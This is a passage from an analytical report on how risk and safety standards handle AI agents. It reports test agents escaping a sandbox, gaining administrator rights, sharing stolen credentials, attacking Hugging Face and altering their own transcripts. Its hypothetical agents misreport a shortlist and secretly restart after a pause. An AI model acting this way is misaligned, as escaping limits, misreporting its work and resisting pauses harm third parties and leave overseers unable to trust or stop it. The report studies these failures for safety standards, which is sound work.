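Two findings fit this explanation less well. According to METR, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the other agents useful information. An agent that seeks access only for its own task would not do that. OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar access-seeking in training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no button to set it. The agent gained full control of its machine, used it to change the time and received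 a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. The agents may therefore have been repeating a learned habit, which could also appear in tasks where extra access has no use.

### Safeguards against a system that looks for gaps

The one-in-a-million figure for two independent safeguards assumes that both have to fail on the same demand. An agent that gets past the first safeguard and keeps its access can work on the second separately. If each safeguard stops all but one attempt in 1,000, the agent needs on average 1,000 attempts at each, or 2,000 in total, rather than the million it would need if it had to start again every time.

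Agents that communicate can also divide the attempts among themselves. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, so the others did not have to look for them. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is also an average over ordinary demands, so an agent that searches for requests a filter misses could make the filter fail close to 100% of the time.

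OpenAI's safeguards could also fail from a common cause. The barrier between the agents and the barrier to the internet both depended on Artifactory, and the agents used it to get around both. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that companies should expect models to attack those controls.

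Independence is harder to achieve when the safeguards are AI models too. If a second model reviews every command before an agent runs it, but both models were trained on similar text, they may accept the same bad argument. Most of the models in the simulation of the UK AISI incident shared Mythos 5's weakness, so choosing a reviewer from another supplier does not guarantee that it will lack the agent's weakness. Engineers have decades of data on valves that fail together, but no comparable record exists for language models, so it would be hard to justify even an estimate that 10% of failures have a common cause.

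Some evidence supports the use of AI reviewers. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the incident's records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But a reviewer needs accurate records, and METR found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had altered their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they ran. The alterations METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

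### Gaining access often injures nobody

On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights in Artifactory, twelve days before the start of the agent activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. An assessor working from Guide 51 would also have had no harm to record, because nobody was hurt and nothing was broken. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. It is doubtful whether this counts as damage to property. OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses and resumed its tests on 7 July, and by 9 July an agent had found another route to the internet.

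Even the attack may not qualify as harm under Guide 51. Copying code leaves the original on its owner's server, and stealing credentials does not physically injure anyone. The agents had gained the ability to do far more damage than they did. Under the guide, they were a potential source of harm throughout, but an assessor cannot calculate risk as the guide defines it until somebody can say what injury or damage might follow, how bad it would be and how likely it is.

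The size of a power press limits how much harm it can do. A chemical plant can kill many more people, but the amount of chlorine in its tanks sets a limit. Access has no such limit, because a system can use it to get more access. An example is the software agent from earlier that creates a second administrator account for itself, this time at a company that runs computer networks for banks and hospitals. The figures are invented.

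| What the account eventually leads to | Cost | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted customer records | €1 million | 1 in 1,000 | €1,000 |
| Several hospitals lose their networks | €1 billion | 1 in 1 million | €1,000 |
| A national payment system collapses | €1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | €1,000 |

An assessor who stops at the first row calculates a risk of €1,000, and one who continues to the third gets €3,000. There is no obvious place to stop. The last row is also extremely sensitive to the guessed probability of a collapse. If that probability is one in a million, the row alone comes to €1 million. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion trials without a collapse to support a probability as low as one in a billion.

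A safety engineer would reply that the company should limit the possible harm by restricting what the agent can reach. That is good advice and fits Guide 51's preference for inherently safe design. But the severity estimate is then only as reliable as the restriction, which a power-seeking system may get around.

### One event, 80 events or 700

Engineers estimate hardware failure rates from records of past failures. OpenAI calls the July incident the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. If that is right, there were no known cases before July from which to estimate how often such attacks happen.

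It is now unclear how many cases to count. If each agent is a trial, 700 out of tens of thousands attacked, or a few percent. But the agents influenced one another. According to METR, of 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, so these were not about 480 independent failures. If each test programme is a trial, there was one failure, and the number of comparable programmes is not public.

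There may be a larger record of near misses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a lawsuit filed in November 2026, states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models attacked real systems during tests. METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such searches could show how often these incidents happen, provided they also counted the runs in which nothing happened.

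Even a good rate would apply only to the models it was measured on. A valve installed next year will closely resemble one from last year, but next year's model may be much more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face. The rate also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software around its public product can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. For a hardware safeguard, a reduction of 100 to 1,000 times would correspond to level 2. But OpenAI measured this reduction in only one kind of test, and it may be smaller where the incentives are different.

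Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found the same confusion between test results and probabilities across the field. Of the 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or solely on pass rates. They recommend calling such a result an "observed frequency" and multiplying it by how often the situation arises in real use. For example, one model failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm. Such requests make up about 0.05% of real conversations, so roughly one conversation in 100,000 would involve a failure.

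The correction is sensible for user requests but harder to apply to power-seeking, because the system can affect how often the situation arises. OpenAI's agents first encountered a blocked task by accident, but then searched for credentials and created many more opportunities to use them.

### Scales, experts and counting access

Standards writers have never required precise figures for everything. IEC's contents list for Part 5 of IEC 61508 includes examples of risk classes and of a *risk graph*, a decision tree that leads from broad judgements about consequences, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm to a required integrity level. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is similarly flexible. It includes a note that severity need not be numerical, and it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable.

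Qualitative scales avoid false precision, but an assessor still has to choose a severity for the agent's second account. Choosing "no injury" puts it in the lowest class, while considering the worst conceivable outcome puts every agent with a password in the highest class, so that the scale no longer distinguishes careful designs from careless ones. Written reasons would help, but they seem to be rare. Only 36 of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed grade severity at all, and 14 of those give a principled justification.

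The chance of avoiding harm is the more useful part of a risk graph here, because an assessor can ask how long it would take someone to notice unwanted access and revoke it. OpenAI took nine days to discover and shut down the administrator access its agents gained on 26 June. A company can measure this delay and shorten it without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Expert judgement can also substitute for data, and hardware calculations rely on it more than their decimal places suggest. The 61508 Association notes that engineers typically take the most conservative common-cause share without properly evaluating it. Experts have much less evidence about power-seeking. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 1% and another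 30%, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on an event that has never happened. Experts could build a record on smaller questions, such as how many agents will try to leave their sandbox in next month's tests.

The most promising reply is to treat acquired access as a *hazardous situation*, a term that Guide 51 applies whether or not harm follows. Chemical plant operators record an overpressure even when the relief valve opens and nothing bursts. An AI developer could likewise record each time an agent obtained access it did not need, how long it kept that access and what it could reach. If the developer's rules had also required a halt after such an event, the staff who responded to the alert on 27 June would have had to stop the test.

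This would give engineers something to count, although two difficulties remain. A hazardous situation requires a hazard, and a hazard requires possible harm, so somebody still has to connect the access to an injury or to damage. That is easy for a hospital network but harder for a platform that hosts datasets. (Some newer documents avoid this step by naming loss of control as a risk in its own right.)

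It is also hard to decide which access an agent did not need. OpenAI's agents created their first message board in May with credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software. They exploited no vulnerability, so a list of forbidden systems would not have caught them. OpenAI also points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. A company could define permitted access by purpose, such as by allowing an agent to use Artifactory only to install packages. Checking this would require monitoring what agents do with their permissions as well as which permissions they hold.

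### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Before estimating risk, an assessor decides which uses of a product to examine. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for a system, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems.

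CEN-CENELEC's definition of misuse goes further than Guide 51, which mentions only human behaviour, by referring to other systems. That reference seems to fit 1,200 agents on a message board, but the definition still begins with "use of an AI system". OpenAI was using its agents as it intended, to measure their hacking skills, and nobody used them to attack Hugging Face. One could say that the agents used one another, but CEN-CENELEC define a user as a person, and their notes on the definition concern users' behaviour and whether the misuse was intentional.

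A defender of the Act could answer that the attack belongs under intended purpose. A press that makes an unintended stroke during normal work endangers the operator during intended use, so the risk needs no separate category. Likewise, an agent that breaks out during an ordinary test creates a risk during its provider's intended use. This is probably the best reading of the Act, and it means that power-seeking is not outside the duty to manage risk merely because no user asked for it.

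The reading is less useful as a guide to what assessors should look for. An engineer who knows the intended use of a press can work out where hands will be, because the press has only one dangerous movement. But an agent with a command line can do thousands of things, few of which can be predicted from a description of its purpose. Under SC 42's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can modify its intended domain of use, whereas under the Act the provider fixes the intended purpose in writing.

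Committees could add a third category for *reasonably foreseeable system behaviour*. It might cover actions that nobody requested but that could be expected from the system's training, tests or earlier incidents. An assessor would then have to consider what the agent might do if its task proved impossible, which nothing in the two existing definitions prompts them to do.

If committees limited the new category to products on the market, it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it had no instructions or sales materials that would establish its intended purpose. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

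### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. His argument does not depend on anyone having been injured. In the complaint, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He thus applies foreseeability to the agents' own actions as well as to how people used them.

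OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But its own findings suggest that these events were closely connected. The impossible tasks led agents to probe their surroundings, which is how they found the message board, and the agents that worked longest were the most likely to do so. If the three events were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, they would coincide once in a million tests. Because they seem to be connected, their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, for the same reason that those of the two valves could not.

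The history also supports Bonta. On 8 May, an agent attacked Artifactory in a failed attempt to reach the internet. Others had succeeded by 26 May, when a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. By the time OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, it also knew that agents had gained administrator rights. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face with a malicious dataset, but it was much easier to predict that some agent would try to get out again, and that was the prediction that mattered for prevention. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals, but reports that the significance of the agents' communications was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

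If a legal or technical standard based on foreseeability covered only what a company actually knew, it could give developers a reason to test their models less, since they would then foresee less. The word "reasonably" is meant to prevent this by including what a competent developer would have found out, which courts can judge partly from other companies' experience. Boone quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as objecting that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also weakens any argument that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

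## What AI standards mean by autonomy and control

SC 42's vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), defines an *autonomous* system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside interference or supervision. A system that can change its own goal is one of the central worries in AI alignment. The standard also defines a *heteronomous* system, which operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight, and an *automated* system, which functions without human intervention "under specified conditions".

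An airbag is automated because it inflates without anyone pressing a button, but it is not autonomous because it cannot take on a new purpose. SC 42 credits its definition of automation to a 2015 IT vocabulary. Its entry for autonomy has no source note, so the committee seems to have written that definition itself. The contrast between autonomy and heteronomy goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous person follows principles of their own making. The ISO/IEC term is therefore closer to personal autonomy than to what most engineers mean by autonomous cars.

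Suppose a recruitment firm uses an AI agent built on a large language model to read and rank applications, write to applicants and book interviews. On Friday evening a recruiter asks it to shortlist, by Monday morning, ten applicants with at least five years' experience. Only six qualify. Over the weekend the agent changes the search filter to three years, adds four people and reports that it has found ten qualified applicants.

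Whether this agent is autonomous depends on what counts as its goal, and the standard does not define "goal" among its AI terms. If the goal was the recruiter's request, the agent replaced it with an easier one and is autonomous. If the goal was to deliver a full shortlist, the agent changed only the means, which does not make it autonomous. If every intermediate target counts as a goal, nearly all planning software is autonomous, including a satnav that changes route to avoid traffic.

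The phrase "intended domain of use" has a similar problem, because a system can leave the domain people intended for it but can hardly modify what they intended. OpenAI's agents went far outside their intended domain when they attacked Hugging Face, but they were mostly still trying to pass the test they had been given, so on a strict reading they were not autonomous.

### Objectives that people set

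ISO/IEC define an *AI system* as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Taken literally, this would exclude a system that replaced its objectives with ones nobody had defined, although such a system is where a standard is most needed. SC 42 probably meant the definition to describe what engineers build the system to do, in which case the system would still qualify. But then an assessor can apply the definition without asking which objective the system actually pursues.

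A system can also have the wrong goal without changing it. The assistant that learned from users' ratings to report unfinished work as finished got the wrong goal from training itself. People chose the ratings, so under the standards' definitions it is a non-autonomous system with human-defined objectives, the same classification as an assistant that reports its work truthfully.

Even when a system changes its goal, ISO/IEC treat this as a category of system, not as a hazard. They list "autonomy" alongside "data mining" and "expert system". An assessor could describe a product as "autonomous", much as one might describe a press as "hydraulic", and then look for hazards elsewhere. A vocabulary can reasonably leave hazards out, since a definition of voltage does not need to warn about electric shock. But the 1999 edition of Guide 51 listed electric shock as a hazard, and an assessor needs a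 similar prompt to ask what a system might do with a goal nobody chose.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging, reproduces that definition. An implicit objective can be one that nobody wrote down, such as earning high ratings. Recital 12 of the Act adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The Act's wording describes the rating-trained assistant much better than "human-defined objectives" does.

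The Act is less helpful on autonomy. It describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", where ISO/IEC write "varying levels of automation". Recital 12 explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and an ability to operate without human intervention, which is close to what ISO/IEC call automation. CEN's draft uses the Act's wording without defining autonomy, and separately includes the 2015 definition of automation. A reader who looked up "autonomy" in ISO/IEC 22989 could wrongly conclude that the Act is about systems that change their own goals.

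### The conflict with other engineering definitions

bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, criticises the ISO/IEC definition for contradicting others in use. A 2017 report from the German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous only if it can achieve a *predetermined* goal independently, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. In its ALFUS framework for unmanned vehicles, the US standards institute NIST similarly refers to goals "assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. Under both definitions, people or other systems supply the goal and the autonomous system works out how to reach it.

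bidt also ask how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. This is a good question to put to a manufacturer, who would struggle to sell a delivery robot that might take up gardening. But a system can change its goal without anybody wanting it to, and engineers need a word for that. The trouble is that SC 42 chose a word that most engineers already use for something else. If a supplier describes its product as "fully autonomous", a buyer who follows acatech will expect it to carry out orders without help, whereas one who follows ISO/IEC should expect that it may stop carrying them out.

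The EU's Machinery Regulation uses another definition, in which autonomous mobile machinery has a mode where all essential safety functions work without permanent interaction with an operator. As bidt points out, a machine would stop being "autonomous" as soon as one of those functions failed, when it would be more natural to say that it was no longer safe. The literal reading of "AI system" has the same flaw, because a product stops meeting the definition when something goes wrong.

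The recruitment agent gets a different answer depending on the definition:

| Definition | Does the agent qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated (ISO/IEC 22989) | Yes | It worked all weekend without intervention |
| Autonomous (ISO/IEC 22989) | Unclear | "Five years" may or may not have been part of its goal |
| Heteronomous (ISO/IEC 22989) | Unclear | The recruiter could have intervened, but nobody was watching |
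| AI agent (ISO/IEC 22989) | Yes | It responds to its environment and acts to achieve "its goals" |
| AI system (ISO/IEC 22989) | Yes | The firm uses it for objectives that people set |
| AI system (AI Act) | Yes | Its objectives may be explicit or implicit |
| Autonomous (acatech) | Yes, for most requests | It reaches set goals without detailed programming |
| Autonomous (ALFUS) | Probably, if applied to software | It plans and acts on goals a person assigned |
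| Autonomous mobile machinery (EU) | No | It is not a machine that moves |

### How controllability works

The firm needs to be able to stop the agent, whatever the agent is called. SC 42 covers this in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). In its introduction, heteronomous systems range from "no external control to direct control", so the agent is heteronomous even on a weekend when nobody is watching it. This settles one of the unclear rows in the table.

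Controllability is the property that lets a *controller* (an authorised person or another external agent) intervene in how a system functions. To be controllable, the system must be able to represent its states to the controller and must accept and execute the controller's instructions. A state is a stage of operation, such as "searching", "sending emails" or "paused". The controller can learn the current state by requesting values from the system, receiving signals from it or watching its physical behaviour.

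Controllers act through *control points*, such as a switch or a software function. The recruitment agent's control points might be a pause button, the search filter and the permission to send email. A controller who wants to stop rejection letters needs only the email permission. ISO/IEC call the subset of control points needed for a given purpose the *span of control*. When control passes from one controller to another, the first releases a set of control points and the second takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The transfer alone does not change what the system does.

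Transferring control from an agent to a person takes time. Suppose the agent starts sending rejections to 900 applicants, one every two seconds, and a recruiter needs ten minutes after an alert to log in and see what is happening. By then, 300 people have been sent a rejection. The firm could have the agent pause automatically at every alert. But if 19 alerts in 20 are false and each pause delays work by an hour, false alarms cause 19 hours of delay for every real problem the firm catches.

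ISO/IEC include such losses in the *cost of control*, which covers both the resources spent and the effects on the surroundings. They say a transfer of control should stay within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". They give no figure, which is understandable because the right limits depend on the product. ISO/IEC also warn that some side effects cannot be undone, and give material processing and manufacturing as examples. Sending an email is another example.

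TS 8200 has a clause on verification and validation, which covers functional and non-functional tests and gives examples of the documents testers should produce. A basic test would check whether the system reaches its target state, such as "paused", when the controller requests it. If a laboratory tells the system to pause 300 times and it does so every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. Testers also have to check whether the list of the system's states is complete. This is fairly easy for a power press, but ISO/IEC concede that for deep learning "unidentified states can always exist", because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

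### A system that resists or misreports

The first condition of controllability assumes that the system represents its state accurately. The recruiter read "ten qualified applicants" and had no reason to intervene. Two of the three ways to observe a system rely on information the system supplies. The third is to watch its physical behaviour, but a software agent has little of it to watch. The closest substitute is an outside record of the agent's actions, such as a database log showing that the filter changed on Saturday at 2 a.m. This works only if the agent cannot edit the log, and some of the agents METR studied had altered their own transcripts.

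ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI task and an external one that controls it. This separation is useful because a false report from the agent does much less damage if the external system keeps its own records. But the specification "does not impose specific settings" for how to observe states, so a developer can follow it while relying entirely on the agent's own reports.

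ISO/IEC also class uncertain states as unsafe, so the firm could treat the agent as unsafe whenever nobody can check its reports against an independent record. The firm could not apply this rule to every kind of uncertainty, because a deep learning system can always have unidentified states. The agent would then always count as unsafe, and nobody could use it.

The second condition is that the system accepts and executes instructions. A system is in an *out of control state* if it "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". ISO/IEC list communication interruption, "system defection", resource limitation and security among the possible reasons. "System defection" would aptly describe an agent turning against its controllers, but ISO/IEC do not define the term, and it may be a mistake for "defect".

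Suppose the recruitment agent receives a pause command, schedules a task that will restart it in an hour, and then pauses. It has listened to and executed the command, and the dashboard correctly shows "paused". When it restarts, it can obey the next pause command in the same way. It never enters an out of control state as ISO/IEC define it, even though the recruiter cannot keep it stopped.

The advice on failed transitions is also unsuited to such a system. If a system does not reach the intended state, ISO/IEC suggest that it can return to its original state and then either try again or stay there. This is sensible for software that crashes while loading an update. But if an agent resists being paused, returning it to its original state leaves it running, which is what the controller was trying to stop.

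SC 42's list of reasons for losing control is open-ended, so a competent engineer could include resistance in it. The definition of a *safe state* is also broader than anything in Guide 51. It means a state that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", so the agent's secret restart would make its state unsafe even if nobody was hurt.

The specification gives no reason to test for resistance. According to the instrumental convergence argument, an agent has the most to gain from avoiding a pause when the pause would stop it from finishing a task. Pausing an idle agent three hundred times therefore provides almost no evidence about whether it would resist a pause in the middle of a task. A better test would pause the agent when it was nine names into a list of ten, with a deadline approaching, and check an hour later that it was still paused.

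### Human oversight in the AI Act

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems such as the firm's recruitment agent. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene with something like a stop button.

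On Monday morning the recruiter has all these powers but no reason to use them. The Act does warn of excessive trust, but it treats this as a bias in the overseer. If she has checked 200 of the agent's shortlists and found one mistake, it is reasonable for her to trust the next one. Showing her the filter settings next to the list would help more than training her to be more sceptical.

VDE also write that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. Of all the duties, this comes closest to addressing a system that resists control. However, the wording is from Recital 73, where it applies only "where appropriate", and Article 14 does not repeat it. For the recruitment agent, such a constraint might be a permission system that prevents it from creating scheduled tasks.

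The Act has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The second check protects much less against error if both people rely on the same misleading match score, because they can both make the same mistake.

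JTC 21 is turning Article 14 into a standard. It first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in prEN 18229-1, according to the Serbian standards body ISS (2025). It has since limited Part 1 to logging and moved oversight to Part 3. The German edition of that draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comments until 7 October 2026.

Part 3 has three categories of oversight: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The recruitment firm might review shortlists afterwards but require an alert whenever the agent changes a filter. DIN's contents list also includes clauses on reaction time, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The last of these would matter for an agent that sends 300 letters in ten minutes.

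The draft sets functional requirements for four interventions: disregard, override, reverse, and transition to a safe state. The recruiter can easily disregard or override the shortlist, but she can reverse a rejection letter only by sending an apology. No clause heading refers to a system that works against its overseers, though a provider could include that scenario when identifying risks.

Part 1, on logging, may do more to expose resistance. CEN defines an event to include an expected change "which does not occur", so an ignored stop command counts as one. The draft also has a clause on protecting logs, and it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. But the logs are "automatically generated by an AI system". If the agent itself writes them, an auditor has only the agent's own record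 of what happened.

### Amendments and work on agents

SC 42 is updating its vocabulary to cover generative AI. Voting on the draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), closed in November 2025, and the European edition is due in March 2027. The draft adds definitions of terms such as large language model, prompt and foundation model, but leaves the definitions of autonomy, AI agent and AI system unchanged.

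It does add a passage on alignment to the clause on societal impact. ISO/IEC describe AI alignment as the effort to ensure that "AI system use and outcomes" match human values and expectations. Safety alignment is the part of this effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use. Under this description, alignment concerns results, not what the system is trying to achieve. An agent therefore counts as aligned as long as enough good applicants apply, even if it would lower the requirements whenever there were too few.

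ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* is due a second amendment, which SC 42 registered in October 2025 without announcing its subject. The amendment would be a good opportunity to define "goal" and to distinguish the goal people assign to a system from the goal its behaviour serves. The committee is also preparing ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was open for comments until February 2026.

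Most of the new work on agents focuses on other problems, such as security and identity. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to support secure and interoperable agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST asked for comments on securing agents and on a concept paper about identity. Reliable identities would help the recruitment firm prove which agent changed the filter, and good security would limit what else that agent could reach. Neither would show whether the agent had changed its goal.

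The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is defining terms for AI agents, but only in networks. Its project *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* is meant to replace inconsistent terms in several of the agency's work items, and the agency plans to finish it in the third quarter of 2027.

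## Widening the definition of harm: ethical harm and fundamental rights

A change in an agent's goal matters to a risk assessment only if it could lead to something that counts as harm. Guide 51 defines hazard, risk and safety in terms of harm, so a committee can widen all three by redefining harm. BSI took a similar approach for robots in 2016, when it introduced the term "ethical harm". JTC 21 is redefining harm itself for AI systems in prEN 18228, a draft standard that includes interference with fundamental rights.

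### Ethical harm in BS 8611

BS 8611, revised in 2023, is BSI's guide to the ethical design and use of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The 2016 edition, which they quote, defines *ethical harm* as anything "likely to compromise" psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An *ethical hazard* is a potential source of such harm, and *ethical risk* is the probability of that harm, given the "frequency and severity of exposure" to a hazard. Designers assess all three alongside physical harms, hazards and risks.

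The guide lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, addiction, loss of employment, breaches of privacy, and anthropomorphisation (treating a robot as a person). A designer who works through this list has to consider whether the robot deceives anyone, which nothing in Guide 51 would prompt them to do.

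Deception is listed as a hazard, though, so it matters only if it could compromise someone's well-being. Suppose a chatbot's covert remarks about interest rates swing a referendum on capping them. "Societal well-being" might cover this case, but supporters and opponents of the cap would disagree about whether society was worse off.

BSI's definition of ethical risk in BS 8611 also departs from Guide 51's formula. It applies severity to the exposure rather than the harm, so it doesn't measure how bad the harm is. If the same exposure to a talking toy is as likely to disappoint a child for an afternoon as to leave her unable to make friends, the definition treats the two risks as equal. Taken literally, the phrase "likely to compromise" also excludes a robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a mental breakdown, because that outcome is unlikely.

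### A teddy bear with a chatbot

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. It recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings and crawls. It has cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs in the cloud. In child-minder mode, parents can watch, listen and speak through it. The assessment covers 13 hazards, including these seven:

| Hazard | What could happen | Likelihood | Proposed remedy |
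|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | An audible crawling sound |
| Overheating battery | In the extreme case, a fire | Medium | Lower-risk batteries |
| Addiction | The child neglects her family | Medium | The bear "needs to sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | No language that suggests feelings |
| Overtrust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A notification, and the parents' own voices |
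| Overtrust by the parents | They rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove child-minder mode |
| No data log | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | A secure recorder inside the bear |

The ratings follow the definition of ethical risk in measuring likelihood but not severity, so a stumble and a fire are both rated medium. However, Winfield and Winkle recommended removing child-minder mode because they judged the consequences of that risk to be so severe. Removing the mode would also solve the problem of the child not knowing who is listening, and no notification would be needed because the bear could not transmit to the parents. Guide 51 puts this kind of remedy first.

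The remedy for deception is weaker. The chatbot would never say "I like you", but the bear would still turn its face towards the child and respond to her hugs, and she could easily conclude that it was fond of her. A more modern bear, trained to keep children playing, might also learn to say that the day was boring until she came home, which would pass a simple filter for words such as "like" and "love".

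Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the method is subjective and depends on how well a team imagines what could go wrong. They identified several hazards missing from BS 8611's list, including weak security. They also note that psychological hazards such as overtrust have no agreed measures and that cultural differences may affect who is at risk. They therefore advise designers to consult psychologists and a wide range of users.

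Chemical engineers rely less on imagination when they use HAZOP, in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "other than" to every function of a plant. This could work for RoboTed too. "Late", applied to the notification, describes a child who tells the bear a secret before she learns that her parents are listening. "Other than", applied to storytelling, might prompt the team to ask whether the bear's stories could make her afraid to switch it off. None of the 13 hazards in the original assessment involves the bear exceeding its task or resisting control. That is understandable for a toy that shuffles across the floor, but an assessment of an agent with an email account would need to cover both.

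BS 8611 is guidance, not a code of practice, and it does not give companies a presumption of conformity with any EU law. RoboTed is fictional, so it shows how the method works but not whether manufacturers use it.

### What prEN 18228 adds and removes

JTC 21's draft, *AI Risk Management*, is meant to have more legal force. It supports the AI Act's duty to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, "or interference with fundamental rights", and the definition omits the word "physical". Unlike SC 42's report on functional safety, the draft starts from the 2014 edition of Guide 51. It also records its changes to that definition, adding interference with fundamental rights and deleting damage to property or the environment.

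*Interference* is the more important addition. CEN-CENELEC define it as "impairment of the protection provided", presumably by a right, and explain that it does not require any detriment. In their example, someone who looks at your personal information without your consent interferes with your privacy even if you lose nothing. Interference can also occur without the affected person knowing, as in covert surveillance. People's perceptions can be used as evidence of interference, but they do not determine whether it occurred.

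This resembles Ripstein's example of the stranger who naps in your bed and leaves no trace. Guide 51 compares people's condition before and after an event, and the nap doesn't change yours. Under the European draft, an assessor asks whether something meant to protect a person has been weakened. If the parents in the RoboTed example secretly listen to a child who believes she is alone with her bear, an assessor could record harm even if she hasn't found out or become upset.

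Under the draft, damage to property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure, counts as harm only when it can injure someone or interfere with a fundamental right. If an AI-controlled factory pollutes a lake that nobody uses, the pollution is harm under Guide 51 but probably not under the draft.

The draft does not apply the deletion to every definition. Its definition of a *hazardous situation* still includes the exposure of property or the environment to a hazard. The draft also copies the AI Act's definition of a *serious incident*, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment", and marks "harm" there as a reference to its own new definition. That definition makes no sense in this phrase, because property has neither health nor fundamental rights. More importantly, a provider could correctly leave an incident out of its risk assessment under the new definition,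 then face that incident and find that the Act treats it as serious.

The drafters presumably removed property because the Act's duty to manage risk does not mention it, but the law does not seem to require the deletion. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "safety" in the Act sometimes includes the safety of property, and that environmental protection is among the Act's stated aims.

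### Absolute and qualified rights

CEN-CENELEC distinguish two kinds of fundamental right. An *absolute right*, such as the right not to suffer torture or degrading treatment, can never be limited, even in an emergency. A *qualified right*, such as privacy, can be limited under certain conditions. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights broadly requires that the limitation be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

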